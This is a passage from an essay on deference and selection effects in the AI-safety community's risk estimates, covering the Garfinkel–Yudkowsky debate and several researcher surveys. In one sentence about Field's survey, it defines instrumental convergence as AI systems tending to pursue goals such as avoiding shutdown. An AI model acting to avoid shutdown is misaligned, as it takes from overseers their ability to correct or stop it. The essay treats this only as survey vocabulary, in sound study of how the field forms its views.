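Several people who disliked Garfinkel's essay agreed with him on this point. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thought the essay much too strong, wrote that "a bunch of people" gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight. Another reader, who considered Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, also thought some people deferred to him too much. Nobody in the discussion counted how many did, but the problem was probably real, since people on both sides agreed about it.

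Deference is hard to tell apart from honest agreement. One reader pointed to Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, as a talented researcher who entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached similar conclusions. Someone replied that MIRI would hardly have chosen a director who disagreed. Both could be right, since Soares may have reached his conclusions independently and MIRI may still have promoted him partly because he agreed with Yudkowsky.

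### Ideas and probabilities

Ngo's main objection was that Garfinkel had confused two kinds of influence. He argued that deference improves big-picture forecasts mainly by showing people which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities matter less. Yudkowsky had been among the first to see that AI might be dangerous, and anyone who develops original ideas in public will inevitably make some bad predictions. Cautious researchers may have clean records only because they never made bold claims. Ngo feared that penalising bold claims would itself create a cascade of deference, as people turned to cautious figures who were also deferring to others.

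Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but thought that whether his probabilities deserved extra weight was a separate question. By 2022 effective altruists already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah supported him with the case of a funder who has to choose between AI safety and preventing pandemics. Preventing a pandemic saves humanity's long-term future only if AI does not destroy that future anyway. If p is the probability of an AI catastrophe, the long-term value of pandemic work is therefore proportional to 1 − p. A funder who moves from 50% to 99.99% reduces that value by a factor of

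(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.9999) = 5,000.

Shah had heard the figure of 99.99% only second-hand. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered view was less extreme, and another participant put it at about 95%, reasoning that Yudkowsky's highest figures assumed there would be no "miracles". At 95% the factor is only 10. Anyone who deferred to Yudkowsky's estimate therefore had to guess it, and the guess could change the factor 500-fold.

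Ngo replied that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's numbers unadjusted. He imagined a project that is valuable only if some of Yudkowsky's main claims are true, which Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and everyone else thinks 10% likely. Someone who regards Yudkowsky as twice as confident as he should be, and gives him 30% of the weight, arrives at

0.3 × (0.9 / 2) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 20.5%.

This is about double the 10% they would reach by ignoring him, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties in such a decision. Shah objected that the likelihood of a project's supporters being right is a poor measure of its value. By that method, no project could seem much more than ten times as good as another. Ngo then explained that he wanted funders to divide their resources among several coherent worldviews. Shah found this reasonable but noted that the size of each share still mattered. Cutting one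 worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget.

Shah's argument is convincing for funders and careers advisers, whose choices depend on the size of the risk. Ngo's is better suited to researchers, who can learn from Yudkowsky's questions while ignoring his estimates. But separating the questions from the estimates gives some support to critics of the field's shared premises, since it means accepting that Yudkowsky influenced what researchers thought about even where they rejected his numbers.

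Ngo saw this influence as a success. Effective altruists had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and Ngo considered that much better evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement than anything on Garfinkel's list. Whether he was right depends on whether they examined the arguments or copied one another, because only in the first case is their agreement evidence that the arguments are good. Holden Karnofsky seems to have examined the arguments. He was publicly rather dismissive of AI risk at first, but came to take it seriously and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

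Participants also disagreed about how much of the field's method came from Yudkowsky. Habryka credited him more than anyone else with the community's habit of making bets and stating probabilities, which the designers of both surveys took for granted. Others replied that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990, and that they had learned to use probabilities from the psychologist Philip Tetlock or the economist Bryan Caplan. Habryka accepted that the habit might have spread without Yudkowsky, but still thought Yudkowsky was probably the person most responsible for it.

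### Garfinkel's second thoughts

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a long list of changes he would make to his essay. He still believed that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers, but conceded that the essay had not shown this. He had set Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights against some bad predictions without explaining how to weigh them. He wrote that he should have either defended the conclusion properly or presented the essay as "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates".

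He also regretted not explaining how he had found his examples. A few years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and got the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He had meant to argue this directly, but realised that the examples he remembered were probably a biased sample. He did not want to spend time on a thorough review, so he called them cherry-picked and published them anyway. Habryka replied that the two clearest failures both came from the same early stage, which left little support for the claim about "each stage".

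Garfinkel withdrew any suggestion that the field had reached a consensus against a sudden takeoff. He claimed only that nobody should have been very confident of one in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters had not yet dealt with several possible objections. Some people had become more sympathetic to a slow takeoff once Christiano and others explained those objections. In hindsight, Garfinkel would also have added caveats to the example about coherence arguments, or dropped it, because Shah and Habryka had shown him a more favourable reading.

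He stood by his claim that direct and indirect deference to Yudkowsky had significantly influenced many people's views. He also still thought that the track records of influential thinkers should be open to public discussion, and that being first with an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of it. That person may be attached to the idea, or may have reached it early only by being more confident than the evidence justified.

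Finally, he argued that Yudkowsky's good influence on the world was no reason to trust his forecasts. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and that a freak magnetic storm had planted the same ideas in his readers' brains. Yudkowsky's beliefs would have been just as accurate, so people would have the same reasons to defer to him. One reader objected that Yudkowsky's decision to publish was a correct judgement about which ideas mattered. The reader also thought it was some evidence in Yudkowsky's favour that many intelligent people had considered his opinions and agreed with them.

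## Whether the spread of answers refutes the charge

A defender of the field can use the two surveys to argue that researchers had not simply adopted Yudkowsky's beliefs. If they had, their answers would have clustered near his. But answers in 2021 ranged from about 2% to 98%, and three quarters of the 2020 answers for the scenario most closely associated with him were 20% or lower.

The argument holds against the strongest version of the charge, that the whole field repeats one man's conclusions. Scott Alexander drew a similar conclusion from the 2020 results, writing on Astral Codex Ten that people in the field "don't have a specific unified picture of what will go wrong". But few critics accuse the whole field of copying, and most deference is partial.

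### How much weight Yudkowsky could have had

The 2021 answers put a rough limit on partial deference. Suppose a researcher forms an all-things-considered view by giving weight w to Yudkowsky's figure, Y, and the rest to an independent impression, x:

answer = wY + (1 − w)x.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports that Yudkowsky recalled putting the risk "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was close to certain. Since x can't be below zero, w can't be larger than the answer divided by Y. The table gives the largest possible weight for three answers.

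| Researcher's answer | Largest weight if Yudkowsky's figure was 50% | Largest weight if it was 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 60% | 32% |

Nine of the 43 people who gave single figures put the risk from misaligned AI at 10% or less, so they cannot have given Yudkowsky's estimate much weight. The median answer was 30%. Someone who gave that answer and believed Yudkowsky's estimate was 50% could have given it more than half the weight. The spread therefore shows that a minority of researchers were nearly free of his influence on this question, but it does not rule out a great deal of influence on the others.

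Even this limit depends on how people combine opinions. Some forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds. With that method, a person who starts at one in a million and gives equal weight to someone at 95% ends up at about 0.4%, which is still very low even though the other person's opinion got half the weight. But few people in the field can have started that low, because they would have had little reason to join it.

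### Copying several leaders

Deference to one person produces agreement, but deference to several people who disagree produces spread. Imagine 75 researchers who have never thought about the risk for themselves. Each copies one of five leaders, who put it at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 80%, and each leader has 15 followers. The median answer is 10%, and the mean is

(2 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 80) / 5 = 23.4%.

In the 2020 survey, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 23%. The 75 respondents could have produced the same two averages without thinking for themselves.

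Copying would also make the averages less precise than they appear. In the example, the standard deviation of the answers is about 29 percentage points. If 75 people had answered independently, the standard error of the mean would be 29/√75, or about 3 points. But only five people did, so the standard error is really 29/√5, or about 13 points. A reader who treated all 75 answers as independent would think the average about four times as precise as it was.

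Copying could also have produced much of the disagreement about scenarios. Suppose each of the five leaders gives 40% to a different named scenario, 10% to each of the other four, and 20% to "other", and the followers again copy everything.

| Statistic | Pure copying | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median for each named scenario | 10% | 10% to 12.5% |
| Mean for each named scenario | 16% | 15% to 18% |
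| Median for "other" | 20% | 20% |
| Mean absolute deviation for "Superintelligence" | 9.6 points | 13 points |
| Correlation between two named scenarios | −0.25 | weak |
| Middle half of answers for "Superintelligence" | all 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Highest answer for each named scenario | 40% | at least 70% |

The example uses figures invented to fit, so the match isn't evidence that anyone copied. But it shows that similar medians, a moderate deviation and weak correlations can't rule out copying. The field was much less divided than the six completely certain camps imagined in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, but people who copied less certain leaders would also be much less divided than those camps.

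The last two rows fit the real answers badly, because those answers varied more than five sets of copied figures could. Copying would be easiest to see in individual answers, which Bensinger published with the names removed. If respondents had exactly copied five leaders, they would have given at most five different pairs of answers to his two questions. Only four pairs came from more than one person, and none came from more than three people. The 43 respondents therefore gave at least 35 different pairs, which rules out exact copying of a handful of leaders.

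The spread of answers doesn't rule out the possibility that respondents blended the views of a few leaders. A researcher who gives two thirds of the weight to a leader at 10% and one third to a leader at 80% will answer about 33%, a figure that neither leader gave. With five leaders, followers could reach any answer between the lowest and the highest by varying the weights. Their answers could also include some noise, since many respondents in 2021 called their figures unstable.

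Defenders of the field can reply that choosing between leaders who disagree takes some judgement. Nobody can follow both Yudkowsky and Christiano on how fast AI will improve. But the choice may depend on which of them a person read first or works near, rather than on who has the better argument. FHI's respondents were split between low and high figures, which is some evidence against people copying their colleagues.

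Sam Clarke, who had helped run the 2020 survey, came to share the worry about copying. His October 2022 post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, concerns forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive ("timelines"). He suspected that only a small fraction of the people who gave such forecasts had worked them out for themselves. People might be treating each other's views as independent evidence even if those views all came from the same ten or so people. They would then become overconfident, and groups of friends would converge on a date for no good reason. He thought conversations about the probability of catastrophe probably had the same problem.

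A reader of the post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI was about to reach a certain milestone, which they believed because many clever people they trusted were saying so. The reader spoke to a couple of those clever people, who had also heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions may have been little more than one. Deference made their agreement look like much stronger evidence than it was, although the prediction proved right about a year later.

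### Who joins the field, and who stays

Selection could produce agreement without any deference. Imagine that 1,000 students read the case for AI risk, each alone and with an open mind. Seven hundred find it far-fetched, put the risk at half a percent on average, and choose other careers. The remaining 300 join the field with estimates from 1% to 98% and an average of 30%. A survey of the field would find wide disagreement, and nobody in it would have copied anybody. Yet the average among everyone who read the arguments would be only

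0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 0.5% ≈ 9%.

The economist Philip Trammell describes this process in *Ingroup Deference* (2023), an essay on when effective altruists should trust one another's unusual beliefs. He says later arrivals are concerned about AI partly because those who found the worry plausible stayed and those who found it crazy left. A survey of current members can't measure how many people left.

Respondents can't have been selected very strictly for their probability estimates, because the lowest estimate of AI risk in the 2020 survey was 0.1%. But someone who cares enormously about the far future may think a 0.1% risk is well worth devoting a career to. Respondents may have been selected for their view of what matters and their willingness to take the question seriously. Neither survey had questions about these, so neither could have found agreement on them.

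Trammell suggests looking at how a group came to hold its unusual belief. Outsiders have some reason to move towards the group's view if its members started with ordinary views and changed their minds after research. The number of members is much weaker evidence if they held the belief from the beginning. He illustrates this with a population in which half the people initially give some event a probability of 1/3 and the other half give it 1/2. One of them does some research. There is a 1 in 10 chance that it will justify raising her probability by 1/6 and a 1 in 10 chance that it will justify lowering it by as much. Otherwise, she will learn nothing. Afterwards she reports 1/2.

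She may have started at 1/3 and found something, or started at 1/2 and found nothing. The latter is eight times as likely, so somebody who knows only her answer should raise their own probability by

(1/9) × (1/6) = 1/54,

or about 2 percentage points. Somebody who knows that she started at 1/3 should raise it by the full 1/6, or about 17 points. The same answer is worth nine times as much to a person who knows its history.

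The surveys recorded little about how respondents' views had changed over time. The main exception is that 69% of the 2020 respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Selection would explain why people entered the field believing in that scenario, but not why most of them later thought it less likely. This is the best evidence in either survey that researchers changed their minds after joining, though some may only have changed which leaders they followed.

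Many effective altruists had worried about AI before there was much research on it, so Trammell gave their estimates of AI risk only slightly more weight than other people's. One reader objected that a group can also earn trust by being right, and that effective altruists had always been unusually open to ideas that sounded like science fiction, several of which were coming true. Trammell answered that outsiders could see the same track record, so anyone who gave it more weight needed to explain what outsiders were missing.

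### Does learning the arguments make people worried?

If the arguments themselves persuade people, experts who know more about AI safety should be more concerned. To test this, Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied.

He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among experts who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41%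 of the others.

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate the risk of catastrophe, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). Part of the correlation probably comes from differences between professions. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate the risk was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

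Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the literature. The correlation between familiarity and concern fits that explanation, but selection would explain it just as well, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. An AI safety fellowship, for example, teaches the vocabulary to people who chose to apply. Trammell compares this to the position of Sikh scholars, who presumably know the arguments for and against Sikhism better than anyone else but should still learn something from the fact that most people never found the religion plausible enough to study.

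Field's survey also included a small experiment that could separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the article.

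This is weak evidence for selection. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and the readings took less than five minutes, whereas people who join the field spend years with the arguments. To find out how those years affect people's opinions, somebody would have to record students' opinions before they encounter the subject and follow both those who stay and those who leave.

### Who chose the questions

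Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have shaped the field most by deciding what it would argue about. The 2020 team defined existential catastrophe in Bostrom's words and named one scenario after his book. It chose its five scenarios because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions. A respondent could give the "Superintelligence" scenario 1% and still accept that it was one of the main possibilities to consider.

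One reader of Clarke's post described being influenced in this way. Yudkowsky's account of dangerous AI had made sense to the reader in 2014–15, but the reader had mostly been deferring to him, "because I had noticed how much smarter he was than me on these things". More recently, one forecaster had shifted the reader's timelines in one direction, and several people, including Yudkowsky, had shifted them in the other. Someone like this could give a survey figure unlike anyone else's and still have taken the basic premise on trust.

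However, the median respondent in 2020 gave only half of the probability to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes over, and the rest to war, misuse and "other". Much of the field was therefore worried about dangers that had little to do with Yudkowsky's argument. Most of the scenarios respondents described under "other" had no public write-up, so respondents can't have taken them from a famous essay, although they might have heard them from colleagues.

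The half is less impressive than it looks, however. Three of the six options were takeover scenarios, so a respondent with no opinion at all, who divided the probability equally, would also have given them

3 × (1/6) = 50%.

Most respondents favored some options over others, but the group's total may still partly depend on how the team divided the list. If the team had merged the three takeover scenarios and split war into three kinds, the share for takeover might well have been lower.

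The alternatives also came from the same circle, as the team took war from Dafoe and misuse from Karnofsky. A respondent who moved from "Superintelligence" to misuse had left Yudkowsky's scenario for another leading figure's. Respondents put half of the probability outside the takeover scenarios, which is therefore strong evidence against the claim that Yudkowsky set the whole agenda, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a small group did.

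Every field inherits questions from its founders, which is harmful only if newcomers can't replace those questions. Some specialists think the problem is real, including four people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* who thought that many in the AI safety movement do not think enough for themselves. Asking respondents an open question about what could go wrong, before they see any list, would be a better test of who sets the agenda than any question with fixed options.

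### Two opinions in one head

People had trouble discussing the difference between an independent impression and an all-things-considered view until they had words for it. *Independent impression* traces the idea to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion a person holds before taking other people's opinions into account.

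In *Independent impressions*, MichaelA (2021) says he tries to keep track of both his independent impression and his all-things-considered view, and to be clear about which one he is giving, partly to prevent chains of deference. But he tries to act on his all-things-considered view.

Neither the 2020 team nor Bensinger told respondents which of the two to report, and the spread means something different in each case. Take five researchers whose independent impressions are 2%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 98%. Their average is 40%. If each of them knows this average and gives it half the weight, the figures become 21%, 25%, 35%, 50% and 69%. The average hasn't changed, but the distance between the highest and lowest has fallen from 96 points to 48. In general, when everyone gives weight w to the same consensus,

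spread of considered views = (1 − w) × spread of impressions.

A reader surprised by the spread of answers to Bensinger's survey suggested that future surveys ask for both independent impressions and all-things-considered views, and predicted that the latter would be closer together. If the 2021 answers were all-things-considered views, the impressions behind them must have been even further apart, and the case for independent thought is stronger than it seemed. If they were independent impressions, we can't infer from the spread how much the same people defer when they choose a project or make a grant.

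Deferring to a consensus makes researchers' answers more alike, while deferring to rival leaders can preserve or widen their differences. If researchers did a lot of both, their answers could be as spread out as if they did neither. Disagreement is therefore a poor measure of deference, and a survey meant to measure deference has to include questions about it.

Even a direct question would leave some doubt, because people can defer without noticing. In the discussion of Clarke's post, one participant pointed out that a listener who hears "AI is N years away" with technical reasons attached may believe the reasons only because of who gave them, and has heard only the reasons the speaker chose to pass on. Clarke admitted to doing something like this many times.

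### Whom people said they followed

In October 2022 Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to on AI timelines, and 91 people replied. He and McCaffary published the results in March 2023 as *Deference on AI timelines*. Respondents could name a first, second and third choice, and could include their own independent impression among them.

The two most frequent answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had forecast advanced AI by comparing the computing power it would need with that of biological brains. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. When Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed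 slightly but the overall pattern stayed the same.

On this question, the person respondents followed most was not a founder of the field. The results fit the example of 75 people and five leaders better than they fit a field devoted to Yudkowsky. Clarke and McCaffary grouped three of the leaders, Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, together because the three shared assumptions, so a person who named all of them may have been relying on one line of argument.

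The survey probably understates deference. One commenter on the results suggested that some of the less famous people whom respondents named were following Cotra or Yudkowsky, and that people with their own forecasts had more reason to reply because "it's cool to say you have inside views", meaning independent impressions. Another participant thought this could happen even in an anonymous survey, since people may not like to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own, and proposed reading the results as answering "Who do people claim to defer to?"

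The survey had other weaknesses. Anybody on the two sites could take part, so the 91 respondents were not a sample of alignment researchers. They ranked people but did not say how much weight they gave each one. Clarke and McCaffary let respondents decide how much checking makes a borrowed opinion independent. People may also defer to a different degree on dates, which depend on technical trends, than on whether AI is dangerous.

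### What researchers thought the others believed

Researchers can defer to a consensus only if they know what it is. In 2024 the company AE Studio tested how well alignment researchers knew what their community believed. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports that about 125 researchers rated their agreement with a series of statements, then predicted how the community as a whole would rate the same statements. Nearly all the respondents had found the survey through a post on LessWrong.

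Respondents were good at predicting which kinds of research their colleagues thought promising. The favorites were tests of what AI systems can do and attempts to understand their inner workings, and theoretical work came last. But respondents misjudged several other opinions. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years, yet they predicted that the community did. They expected their colleagues to see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, but most did not. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment in time.

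The mistake about timelines is some evidence against heavy deference. Anyone who had adopted the perceived consensus would have said that human-level AI was less than five years away, and most people didn't. They kept a view they believed was unusual. Still, researchers who gave the perceived consensus even a little weight were moving towards a position that most of their colleagues did not hold. People who expect AI soon may have created the false impression by talking about it more, since they have more reason to.

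Agreement about research priorities is harder to interpret. Researchers may have favored the same projects because those projects were the best, because employers paid for them, or because people they admired recommended them. In written comments, some respondents described the community as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. Berg and colleagues used a language model to summarize these comments and picked out the points they found most important. Their company promotes neglected approaches to alignment, so they had some interest in finding that the field was too narrow. But they published the original comments, so readers could check the summary.

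Researchers were still unsure about one another's opinions in 2026. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward wrote in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026) that the people they talked to often had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. They later asked participants to give their own best guess, which comes closer to asking for an independent impression than either older survey did. But they did not ask whose opinions had shaped that guess, and nobody seems to have repeated Clarke's question about deference since 2022.
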